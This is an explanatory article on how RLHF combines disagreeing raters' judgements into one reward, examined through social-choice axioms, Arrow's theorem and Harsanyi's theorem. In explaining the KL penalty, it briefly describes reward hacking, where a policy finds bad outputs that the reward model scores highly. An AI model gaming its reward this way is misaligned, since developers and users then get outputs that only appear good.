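# Social-choice axioms and the functions that combine raters' rewards in RLHF

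## How many raters' judgements become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly to turn large language models, which are first trained to predict text, into chatbots that answer helpfully and refuse certain requests. The people who judge the outputs, called raters, often disagree, but training maximises one number per output, so a rule must combine their judgements into that number. The study of such rules dates back to Jean-Charles de Borda's work on voting in the eighteenth century and belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision.

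### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers build the reward from many comparisons. For each one, a language model writes two outputs, *a* and *b*, in reply to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier to give than scores.

Next, the developers fit a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, the reward. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of choosing *a* over *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

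$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can determine the gaps between rewards but not the zero point. Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the one that minimises the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

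The last step trains the language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of policy, a rule π that assigns a probability to each possible output *y* for a prompt *x*. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this step:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

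The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and β sets how heavily departures are penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect. Without the penalty, a policy finds odd outputs that score well but are bad, a failure known as reward hacking. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two outputs were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the higher-reward output ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of this field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that a small error in combining people's judgements can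 therefore become a large one in the trained model.

Neither formula indexes the reward r(a) by the rater who compared *a* with something else, and the standard procedure pools all comparisons anonymously.

### Why raters disagree

One could defend pooling raters' choices by treating their disagreement as error. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for such error, since it gives the worse output a 27% chance of being chosen when the reward gap is 1. If all raters share one underlying reward and report it with noise, more data averages out the noise, and there are no separate rewards to combine.

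Some disagreement between raters is noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses that word only for variation due to inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes in running the study, all of which better methods can reduce. It treats disagreement as information when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The evidence suggests that noise is the smaller part. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and traced the majority of cases to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. These disagreements are not deep moral conflicts, but they are not lapses of attention either, since a rater who likes short answers will go on liking them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports, from two sets of human annotations, that disagreement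 often forms separate clusters or opposite poles rather than the small scatter around an average that simple noise would produce.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the name "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. Formally, the reward is a function u(a, z) of the output *a* and a hidden variable *z*, but the reward model receives only *a*. The hidden variable can stand for the rater's identity, a passing error of judgement, a fact available to the rater but not to the system, or the objective the rater was told to apply.

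Their example of the first kind is a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admission. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Family income affects the comparisons, but the reward model's only inputs are the request and the answer. Answers that mention the grant therefore get a lower reward for every user, including the minority who need that information to work out whether they can afford college.

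The objective can also be a hidden variable, and its effect can be measurable even when nobody recorded it. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains one set of comparisons by helpfulness and another by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a spread of rewards for each output, and computed the share of the total variation in reward that the output itself accounts for. This share was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but fell to 0.53 when the halves were mixed without marking which half each comparison came from. A second version of their model gave lower figures throughout, which also dropped for the mixture.

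### What a combining rule may receive

A developer who accepts that raters really differ still has to ask what the data show about them. There are three possible answers, and they limit which rules the developer can apply.

The most informative input is a reward vector, which lists one reward per rater, in a fixed order, for each output. Building it requires a record of who made each comparison and a good deal of estimation. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that every voter in an election can rank every candidate, whereas in RLHF each rater sees a tiny sample of the possible outputs, each output reaches few raters, and the fitted reward has to score outputs that nobody has seen. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, handle this by giving each party (a person or a stakeholder group) its own reward function over features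 that all parties share. They use everyone's comparisons to learn the features, and fit separate weights on those features for each party.

A less informative input is an unlabelled distribution, which lists the rewards an output receives without the raters' names. This is the input when several people score the same output anonymously. Rules that ignore the order of the list lose nothing. For example, the mean and the minimum of (9, 9, 1) are the same in any order. But without names, we can't match a rater's reward for one output with the same rater's reward for another. If one output has the rewards {1, 2, 3} and another has {2, 3, 4}, every rater may prefer the second, or the rater who gave the first a 3 may have given the second a 2 and so prefer the first.

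The least informative input, and the usual one in practice, is pooled comparisons alone, which record only how often raters chose one output over the other in each pair. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half of a population gives three outputs the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Every output then beats every other exactly half the time, so the comparisons can't distinguish the middle output, which gives everyone ½, from the other two, which each give half the population 0. If each group's rewards are known, a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group selects the middle output. A developer who averages the rewards still can't choose, because the mean is ½ for all three outputs.

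Siththaranjan and colleagues try to recover the distribution of rewards from the pooled comparisons by fitting a distribution to each output, assuming that each comparison draws one reward for each of the two outputs independently. This works when the spread of rewards affects how often each output is chosen. In the half-and-half example it has no effect, so three bell curves with equal means fit the data perfectly, whatever their widths. Recording which comparisons came from the same rater can help. Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, whereas two comparisons from each rater can, under mild conditions, identify the whole distribution of rater types.

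*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a growing number of calls to collect preferences from each person or group separately, and notes that this leaves open how to combine them.

### The rules in use

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the rewards that $n$ raters give to one output. A reward functional is a rule that turns this reward vector, or the output's distribution of rewards, into one number to maximise. The common functionals are as follows.

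- The mean, $\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$. This is the utilitarian rule: a unit of reward counts the same whoever receives it.
- The minimum, $\min_i r_i$. This is the maximin or egalitarian rule, which judges an output by its worst-off rater.
- A quantile, $Q_q$: the smallest reward in the list such that at least a share *q* of the raters give that reward or less. With *q* = ½ it is the median, and with *q* close to 0 it is the minimum.
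- The mean minus a penalty for disagreement, $\bar r - \lambda s$, where *s* is the standard deviation of the rewards (their typical distance from the mean) and λ ≥ 0 sets the size of the penalty.
- The sum of logarithms, $\sum_i \log r_i$, for positive rewards only. It ranks outputs exactly as the product of the rewards does, and the product goes by the name of Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash.

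*The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes the mean as the proper target for a reward model of a mixed population. Zhong and colleagues analyse the mean, the minimum and the product. They apply each rule to the parties' expected rewards from a whole policy (policy-level aggregation). An alternative is to combine the parties' rewards for each output and then average over outputs (output-level aggregation). The two methods give the same result for the mean but can differ for the minimum and the product. Quantiles and penalties have no settled name in welfare theory, and researchers who use them tend to describe them in terms of risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues optimise a very low quantile. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) include the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation among their rules for choosing between finished candidate answers.

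Several of these formulas also occur in work on a different problem. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) analyses the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, but applies them to estimates of the same reward from several reward models. The spread among those estimates measures uncertainty, which better data should reduce, whereas raters can still disagree however much data is collected. A good reason to distrust an unreliable estimate therefore does not by itself justify favouring a dissatisfied rater.

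### Four outputs and three raters

A small example shows how much the rules differ. Three raters give rewards to four outputs, and we assume for now that these rewards are exact and comparable between raters. The table also lists each output's Borda score. A rater's favourite earns 3 points, the next output 2, then 1, then 0, so the score counts how often raters prefer the output to another one in the set. Each output is in 9 such comparisons, and dividing its score by 9 gives its Borda count, which is its average probability of winning a comparison. The highest value in each column is in bold.

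| Output | Rewards (raters 1, 2, 3) | Mean | Median | Minimum | Product | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | **9** | 1 | 81 | **6** |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4 | **4** | 64 | 4 |
| C | 3, 6, 6 | 5.00 | 6 | 3 | **108** | 5 |
| D | 1, 2, 19 | **7.33** | 2 | 1 | 38 | 3 |

D has the highest mean, A the highest median, B the highest minimum and C the highest product. Under the penalty for disagreement, the choice depends on λ. The standard deviations are about 3.77 for A, 0 for B, 1.41 for C and 8.26 for D, so the choice is D while λ is below 0.22, A between 0.22 and 0.57, C between 0.57 and 0.71, and B above 0.71.

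Borda count ranks A first and D, which has the highest mean, last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, provided the reward model is flexible enough to give each output any reward. A developer who trains this way therefore uses Borda count even without having chosen a combining rule. Borda count uses only each rater's ranking, not the size of the rewards. If rater 3 had given D a 7 instead of a 19, all three rankings and all four Borda scores would stay the same, but D's mean would fall to 3.33 and A would have the highest mean.

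Unanimity doesn't help in choosing between these outcomes, because for any two of the four outputs, at least one rater prefers the first and at least one prefers the second. Moving from A to D lowers rater 1's reward by eight units and rater 2's by seven, and raises rater 3's by eighteen. Moving from B to C lowers rater 1's reward by one unit and raises the other two raters' rewards by two each. Each rule weighs these gains and losses in its own way, and the rewards alone don't determine which way is right, so judging one choice better than another requires a further standard.

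## The axioms, stated for rewards

Social choice theorists judge combining rules by axioms, which are conditions that a rule must meet for every possible set of rewards. Showing that a rule satisfies an axiom therefore takes a proof, while a single counterexample is enough to show that it fails. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the axiomatic method suits RLHF better than statistical estimation when raters' preferences really differ, since there may then be no shared answer to estimate.

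### Reward functions in, ranking out

The economist Amartya Sen supplied the usual framework in 1970. Let *X* be a set of outputs, and let each of *n* raters have a reward function $r_i$ that assigns a number to every output in *X*. The list $(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ is called a profile. A social welfare functional is a rule *f* that takes a profile and returns a ranking of *X*. The ranking must be complete (it compares any two outputs, with ties allowed) and transitive (if *a* ranks at least as high as *b*, and *b* at least as high as *c*, then *a* ranks at least as high as *c*).

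The reward vector of output *a* is $r(a) = (r_1(a), \dots, r_n(a))$. A reward functional *W* defines a simple social welfare functional, which ranks *a* above *b* exactly when $W(r(a)) > W(r(b))$. Sen's framework also allows rules in which an output's score can depend on the reward vectors of all the outputs.

### Pareto, and a reason to reject it

Weak Pareto requires *f* to rank *a* above *b* whenever $r_i(a) > r_i(b)$ for every rater. Strong Pareto requires the same whenever $r_i(a) \ge r_i(b)$ for every rater and the inequality is strict for at least one. With two raters, both versions require *f* to rank (6, 4) above (5, 3), but only strong Pareto requires it to rank (6, 4) above (6, 3). Pareto indifference requires a tie when every rater gives the two outputs equal rewards.

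These conditions never compare one rater's reward with another's. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) points out that each person's ranking would be enough to state them. They also settle few cases, because real raters seldom all agree. Halpern and colleagues still defend the axiom by arguing that a rule that violates it ignores the strongest consensus raters can express, something no standard voting rule does.

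The best-known argument against even weak Pareto is Sen's. Two people have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Suppose each man's preference decides whether he reads the book or nobody does. Then "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the other man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it, so adding Pareto produces a cycle, which someone who puts personal rights first will avoid by giving up Pareto.

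Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Sen's theorem that democratic RLHF cannot respect the private preferences of more than one rater, but the paper's example doesn't produce the theorem's conflict. In the example, two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and a neutral one. Rater A ranks them neutral, fascist, not fascist, and rater B ranks them not fascist, neutral, fascist. The ranking Mishra derives from their rights is the same as B's and overrides no unanimous preference. The theorem still holds, but its conflict depends on people having preferences about each other's private choices. A developer can avoid the conflict by counting each rater's rewards only for matters that concern that rater.

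### Anonymity, and who counts as one voter

Anonymity requires *f* to return the same ranking when raters exchange their reward functions. For a reward functional *W*, this means that the order of the rewards in a vector doesn't matter, so W(9, 1) = W(1, 9). Suppose instead that *a* has the vector (9, 1), *b* has (1, 9), and *W* ranks *a* higher. After the two raters exchange reward functions, *b* has (9, 1) and *W* ranks *b* higher, which violates anonymity.

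The axiom rules out dictatorship and any milder favouritism between raters. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give two reasons a developer might still drop it. Some evaluators have more experience or better ratings than others, and evaluators who influence one another do not judge fully independently.

Giving groups different weights can still treat people equally. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, defends such weights when they represent population sizes. Suppose 900 people each give an output a reward of 2 and 100 people each give it 8. If the two groups count equally, the mean is 5, and splitting the larger group into two groups of 450 lowers it to 4, although nobody's reward has changed. Weighting by size gives 2.6 in both cases.

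The same question arises for individual raters when their comparisons are pooled for training. Halpern and colleagues define the population's preference as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one output to the other. The Bradley-Terry loss is a sum over comparisons, so the fitted reward can disagree with that preference when some raters submit more comparisons than others. Suppose four raters prefer *b* to *a* and submit one comparison each, while a fifth prefers *a* and submits ten. (In practice these might be ten comparisons between outputs that differ in the same way.) Output *a* wins 10 of the 14 comparisons, or 71%, and the fitted reward gap is ln(10/4) ≈ 0.92 in its favour. A randomly drawn rater prefers *a* only 20% of the time, which would give a gap of ln(4/1) ≈ 1.39 in favour of *b*.

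If the fifth rater swaps opinions with one of the others and everyone still makes the same number of comparisons, output *a* wins only 1 comparison in 14. Pooling therefore violates anonymity between raters, although it satisfies anonymity between comparisons, since it treats each one as if a different person had made it.

Whether raters who label more comparisons should have more influence depends on why the raters disagree. If they all share one reward and make random errors of the same size, every comparison is equally informative, and giving the busy rater's comparisons less weight wastes data. If their preferences differ, the busy rater's preferences count for more in the combined reward, and that may be only because this rater works faster or has more spare time.

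The simplest repair divides the weight of each comparison by the number that its rater submitted. In the example, this restores the 20% but makes the estimate noisier, because one hasty click by an occasional rater now counts as much as ten by the busy one. This repair is not enough when raters see different outputs. Dai and Fleisig note that RLHF does not guarantee which evaluators judge which alternatives. If only one rater judges answers to medical questions, that rater alone determines the rewards for those answers, even if everyone submits the same number of comparisons overall.

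Conitzer and colleagues outline a more thorough remedy. The developer trains a model to predict ratings from the evaluator's features as well as the prompt and the output. The developer then uses the model to predict ratings for a sample of evaluators who represent the affected population, and applies a chosen functional *W* to those predictions. If the predictions are accurate, each person's weight depends on the sample and not on how many ratings they gave. Any scheme that counts people must also tell them apart, because someone with ten accounts would again get ten times the weight. Conitzer and colleagues borrow the term "false-name-proofness" for the property that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts.

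### Two axioms with "independence" in their names

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), if no rater's reward for *a* or *b* changes from one profile to another, *f* must rank *a* and *b* the same way in both. The rewards for all other outputs may change.

Any functional that scores each output using only that output's reward vector satisfies IIA. Whether *a* ranks above *b* depends only on $W(r(a))$ and $W(r(b))$, and neither value depends on the rewards for a third output. The mean, the minimum, quantiles, penalties for disagreement and the sum of logarithms therefore all satisfy IIA, as long as the developer applies them to unmodified rewards.

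Rescaling rewards before averaging them can break the axiom. Suppose a developer rescales each rater's rewards to run from 0 to 1 across the available outputs, then takes the mean. Two raters give *a* the rewards (6, 4), *b* (2, 6) and *c* (2, 2). After rescaling, *a* has (1, 0.5) and *b* has (0, 1), so *a* beats *b* by 0.75 to 0.5. If rater 1 changes the reward for *c* from 2 to 12, *a* has (0.4, 0.5) and *b* still has (0, 1), so *b* beats *a* by 0.5 to 0.45, although neither rater changed a reward for *a* or *b*.

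IIA is attractive in RLHF because a language model samples the candidate outputs at random, and the ranking of two answers should hardly depend on which third answer the model happened to produce. But a developer who has only rankings may have reason to reject the axiom. A rater who places five outputs between *a* and *b* probably feels more strongly about the pair than one who places *a* and *b* next to each other, and IIA rules out using that information. Borda count violates IIA because it uses this information.

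Independence of unconcerned raters requires that when a rater gives *a* and *b* the same reward, changing that shared reward to any other number leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose three raters give *a* the vector (5, 2, 8) and *b* the vector (5, 4, 4). Rater 1 is indifferent, so the ranking must be the same for (1, 2, 8) and (1, 4, 4). The minimum violates this axiom because it ranks *b* higher in the original pair, by 4 to 2, but ties the altered pair at 1.

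This axiom lets a developer ignore people who have no stake in a choice. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) cites the classical result that, with at least three raters, a continuous functional that satisfies this axiom, weak Pareto and anonymity amounts to a sum $\sum_i w(r_i)$, with the same function *w* for every rater. Endriss, who calls the axiom "separability", warns that it is stronger than it seems and that we may not always want it. An egalitarian can object that whether rater 2 is the worst-off person depends on how well off rater 1 is, so rater 1's level can matter even when the choice doesn't affect it.

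IIA applies when the rewards for *a* and *b* stay fixed and those for other outputs change, while independence of unconcerned raters applies when an indifferent rater's rewards for *a* and *b* change. Neither axiom implies the other, since the minimum satisfies only IIA and Borda count satisfies only independence of unconcerned raters. Borda count satisfies the latter because an indifferent rater adds the same amount to both scores.

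### When reward vectors are all that matters

Scoring outputs by their reward vectors guarantees IIA, and a converse also holds. Economists know it as the welfarism theorem. Let *X* contain at least three outputs, and suppose that a social welfare functional satisfies three conditions:

- unrestricted domain: it accepts every possible profile of reward functions;
- IIA;
- Pareto indifference.

Then there is a ranking of reward vectors, the same for all profiles, such that *f* ranks *a* above *b* exactly when that ranking places r(a) above r(b).

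Suppose first that *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are four different outputs, where *a* and *b* have the vectors *u* and *v* in one profile, and *c* and *d* have *u* and *v* in another. By unrestricted domain, *f* must also accept a third profile in which *a* and *c* both have *u*, and *b* and *d* both have *v*. Pareto indifference ties *a* with *c* and *b* with *d* in this profile, so by transitivity *f* ranks *a* against *b* as it ranks *c* against *d*. By IIA, *f* then ranks *a* against *b* in the first profile as it ranks *c* against *d* in the second, so it makes no difference which outputs have the vectors. When the pairs overlap, repeating the same step with a spare output completes the proof.

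The theorem allows information about an output to count only through the raters' rewards. Suppose a developer bans instructions for making weapons by ranking them last whatever the raters think. If every rater is indifferent between such instructions and a harmless answer, the ban still ranks the harmless answer higher, which violates Pareto indifference. Anyone who wants truthfulness, legality or rights to count directly will therefore reject that axiom.

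Unrestricted domain may also fail in RLHF. If a reward model computes everyone's rewards from a few shared features, the third profile in the proof may not exist, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

Not every ranking of vectors can be expressed as a score. Leximin ranks every pair of vectors by comparing the worst-off raters, then the second worst-off, and so on, but Endriss notes that no function from vectors to single numbers reproduces its ranking. RLHF needs a number to maximise, so it can only approximate leximin. Continuous rankings can always be expressed as a score.

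### Two axioms with "consistency" in their names

Reinforcement applies to rules that accept any number of raters. It requires that if a rule ranks *a* above *b* in each of two groups with no raters in common, it also ranks *a* above *b* when the groups are combined. Suppose raters 1 and 2 give *a* the rewards (6, 2) and *b* the rewards (3, 4), while rater 3 gives *a* 5 and *b* 4. The mean ranks *a* above *b* for the first two raters (4 against 3.5), for rater 3 alone (5 against 4), and for all three together (4.33 against 3.67).

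The axiom appeals to a developer who collects data country by country, because without it every national reward model could score *a* above *b* while the merged model scored *b* above *a*. The mathematician H. Peyton Young called the axiom consistency, and Dai and Fleisig use the same name.

Under pairwise majority consistency, one output beats another if more than half of the raters prefer it. If these pairwise results form a single ranking, the rule must return that ranking. In the earlier example with three raters, the outputs had the rewards A (9, 9, 1), B (4, 4, 4), C (3, 6, 6) and D (1, 2, 19). Two of the three raters prefer A to each of the others, two prefer C to B and to D, and two prefer B to D. The axiom therefore requires the ranking A, C, B, D. It doesn't constrain the rule when the pairwise results form a cycle.

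Ge and colleagues describe this axiom as extending Condorcet consistency to rankings. Condorcet consistency requires that an option win if it beats every other option by majority. Only some standard voting rules satisfy the axiom. Utilitarians reject it because majority rule doesn't take into account how much each person stands to gain or lose. Moving from A to D gains rater 3 eighteen units, and the axiom would treat a gain of one unit the same way.

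Dai and Fleisig offer a version of Condorcet consistency for reward models, but they define the group's preference by the expected difference in reward across raters, so the condition depends on the mean rather than on majorities. In the example, this definition ranks D above A even though two of the three raters prefer A.

No rule that treats all raters alike and all outputs alike can satisfy both kinds of consistency. Take six raters, two with each of the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. This group is symmetrical, so such a rule must tie the three outputs. Add three raters with the rankings *bac*, *bac* and *abc*, whose majorities give the ranking *b*, *a*, *c*. Reinforcement, in the usual form that also covers ties, then requires *b* above *a* for all nine raters, since the first group ties them and the second prefers *b*. But five of the nine prefer *a* to *b*, and the majorities of the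 whole group give the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, so the other axiom requires *a* above *b*.

### Transfers between raters

The Pigou-Dalton principle deals with inequality. If rater *i* has less than rater *j*, take an amount δ from *j* and give it to *i*, where δ is at most half the gap between them:

$$W(\dots, r_i + \delta, \dots, r_j - \delta, \dots) \ge W(\dots, r_i, \dots, r_j, \dots)$$

The principle requires (4, 6) to score at least as high as (2, 8). The strict form replaces ≥ with >, so (4, 6) must score higher. In RLHF, the principle compares two outputs whose reward vectors differ in this way, although no rater actually transfers reward to another.

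The axiom assumes that a unit of reward means the same for both raters, and a developer who doubts that has no reason to adopt it. Utilitarians accept the weak form but reject the strict one, because they see no gain in moving a unit from one person to another. Endriss mentions that the maximum rule violates even the weak form, but finds it suitable when the only aim is for at least one person to reach a goal.

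One can accept the principle without always preferring the more equal distribution. Heidari and colleagues compare a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A pure measure of inequality ranks the first distribution higher, although four people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. It would even rank the second distribution below one that reduced everyone to 0.78, a change philosophers call levelling down. Pigou-Dalton by itself does not rank these cases, since the totals differ, and strong Pareto rules out the levelling down.

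### Arrow's theorem

Rules that receive only rankings face a much tighter limit. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, and no rater dictates the result. But if three raters have the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, so there is no ranking to return. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no rule can meet all three conditions and always return a ranking.

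Let there be at least three outputs and a finite number of raters, and consider a rule that turns the raters' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. Suppose it satisfies:

- unrestricted domain: it accepts every combination of complete and transitive rankings;
- weak Pareto;
- IIA for rankings: if every rater orders *a* and *b* the same way in two profiles, so does the rule.

Then one rater is a dictator, meaning that whenever that rater strictly prefers one output to another, the rule ranks the preferred output strictly higher, whatever the other raters prefer.

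In Sen's framework, a rule that receives only rankings is a functional whose result stays the same when raters' rewards change but their rankings don't. The mean is not such a functional. In the earlier example, cutting rater 3's reward for D from 19 to 7 put D below A without changing any rater's ranking. The mean satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and the reward version of IIA, and has no dictator. It escapes Arrow's theorem because it violates the ranking version of IIA, which is stricter. Sen proved that dictatorship still follows if each rater's zero and unit are arbitrary, so numerical rewards allow an escape only if they are comparable between raters in some respect.

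Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF and infers that any voting rule with the required properties must let one rater make every decision. Each rater in this set-up has a reward function, and the impossibility arises because the aggregation rule receives only the rankings those functions produce. A developer with estimates of rewards that are comparable across raters can pass them directly to a functional, as Conitzer and colleagues propose for ratings predicted from evaluators' features.

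Mishra's statement of the theorem also omits unrestricted domain, without which the conclusion doesn't follow. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, presents restricting preferences as a way out of the impossibility. Suppose outputs differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes an output less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. With an odd number of raters and no ties, pairwise majorities then always form a ranking, and majority rule meets the remaining conditions. Preferences over open-ended text rarely have this structure, so this solution applies only in special cases.

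Dai and Fleisig reply more generally that results from social choice theory need adjustment before they apply to RLHF, where raters judge only samples of the possible outputs. For Wojtowicz and colleagues, a further complication is that the alternatives are settings of a model's many parameters rather than items on a list. These differences affect how Arrow's theorem is used, but it still applies, because it holds for any number of alternatives above two, and a rule given only part of each ranking can do no more than one given all of it.

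The theorem does constrain the many developers who have no comparable rewards. Conitzer and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from it than Mishra does. They conclude that a developer who has only rankings must weaken IIA to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes, and can then choose among many rules. In their example with 23 voters and three options, Borda count gives the order C, B, A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which breaks a majority cycle by discarding the narrowest majority in it, gives B, C, A.

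Arrow's theorem does not rule out RLHF, or even democratic RLHF, but developers who use rankings alone must choose which condition to give up. Mishra also recommends that they disclose their voting rule in each model's documentation. That advice doesn't depend on the impossibility claim, because the same 23 ballots produce a different winner under each of the three rules.

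## The mean reward as a utilitarian rule

The mean is the utilitarian rule because it counts every rater's gains and losses equally. For any two outputs *a* and *b*,

$$\bar r(a) - \bar r(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(r_i(a) - r_i(b)\big)$$

The mean reward ranks *a* above *b* exactly when switching from *b* to *a* raises some raters' rewards by more in total than it lowers the others'.

### Which axioms the mean satisfies

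Each verdict follows from the equation above.

- Strong Pareto holds. If no rater gives *a* less than *b* and at least one gives it more, the sum has no negative term and at least one positive term.
- Anonymity holds, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum.
- IIA holds, because the equation contains only the rewards for *a* and *b*.
- Independence of unconcerned raters holds. A rater who gives both outputs the same reward adds zero to the sum, whether that reward is 5 or 500.
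- Reinforcement holds. The sum for a combined group equals the sum for the first group plus the sum for the second, and two positive numbers have a positive total.
- Pigou-Dalton holds in its weak form and fails in its strict form. A transfer adds δ to one term and subtracts δ from another, so (2, 8) and (4, 6) both have a mean of 5. Endriss calls the utilitarian rule "blind" to such transfers.

The proof of strong Pareto also works if raters have different weights, as long as every weight is positive and the same for all outputs. Weights that vary with the output can violate even weak Pareto. A comment under the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives an example. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.) Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at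 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. But if Alice's weight is doubled for the breast cancer cure and Bob's is doubled for the prostate cancer cure, the totals are 180 for the breast cancer cure and 210 for the prostate cancer cure.

A developer can make the same mistake by averaging each output's rewards over only the raters who scored it. Suppose a strict rater would give *a* 3 and *b* 2, and a generous rater would give *a* 9 and *b* 8. If only the strict rater scores *a* and only the generous one scores *b*, then *b* has a mean of 8 and *a* has a mean of 3, although both raters prefer *a*.

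Adding a constant to all of one rater's rewards also leaves the mean's ranking unchanged, because the constant cancels in $r_i(a) - r_i(b)$. Endriss calls this zero independence. It matters in RLHF when rewards are fitted to comparisons, since comparisons don't determine any rater's zero point. Endriss reports that, under mild technical conditions, the utilitarian rule is the only one that satisfies zero independence, anonymity, independence of unconcerned raters, Pigou-Dalton and a version of Pareto.

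Few rules qualify because zero independence and anonymity force a tie between any two vectors with the same total, and weak Pareto puts higher totals above lower ones. For example, (2, 8) and (4, 6) have the same total. Subtracting 2 from both of rater 1's rewards and 6 from both of rater 2's gives (0, 2) and (2, 0). Anonymity ties these vectors, so by zero independence the rule must also tie the original pair. The same subtraction works for every transfer between two raters, and a chain of transfers connects any two vectors with the same total.

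A developer who wants to favour equal distributions must therefore give up anonymity or zero independence. Giving up zero independence means relying on the level of each rater's rewards as well as the gaps between them.

### When one rater outweighs two

In the earlier example with three raters, the mean ranked output D (1, 2, 19) above output A (9, 9, 1), because rater 3's gain of 18 exceeds the other two raters' combined loss of 15. D would stay ahead of A as long as rater 3's reward for D was above 16.

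A larger group reduces each rater's share of the mean but does not limit one rater's influence. If 1,000 raters each lose one unit and a single rater gains 1,001, the mean rises. Endriss gives a similar example with two people, in which the utilitarian rule ranks (101, 0) above (50, 50).

A utilitarian can reply that, if the numbers are right, choosing A over D takes more from rater 3 than it gives the other two. Someone who still rejects D may doubt that 19 accurately measures rater 3's benefit, or may think that raising a low reward matters more than raising a high one. Better measurement could resolve the first objection but not the second, which is a moral disagreement.

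Averaging can also protect a minority. In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of a population would gain 1 from an output and the other 30% would lose *M*. If *M* exceeds 7/3 (about 2.33), the output lowers the mean, so a developer who maximises the mean would reject it. A majority vote would approve the output however large *M* was.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*The Sign Estimator* justifies the population mean as a training target by citing a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem's premises concern choice under risk, and none involves adding up benefits.

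The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A policy's response to a prompt is a lottery over outputs, so the premises can be stated for raters and policies.

1. Each rater's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory. They are complete, transitive and continuous (small changes in probability don't cause jumps in preference), and they satisfy the independence axiom. This axiom requires that if a rater prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q*, mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference unchanged.
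2. Society's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory too. In RLHF, this is the ranking of policies that the developer trains for.
3. If every rater is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This is Pareto indifference, applied to lotteries.

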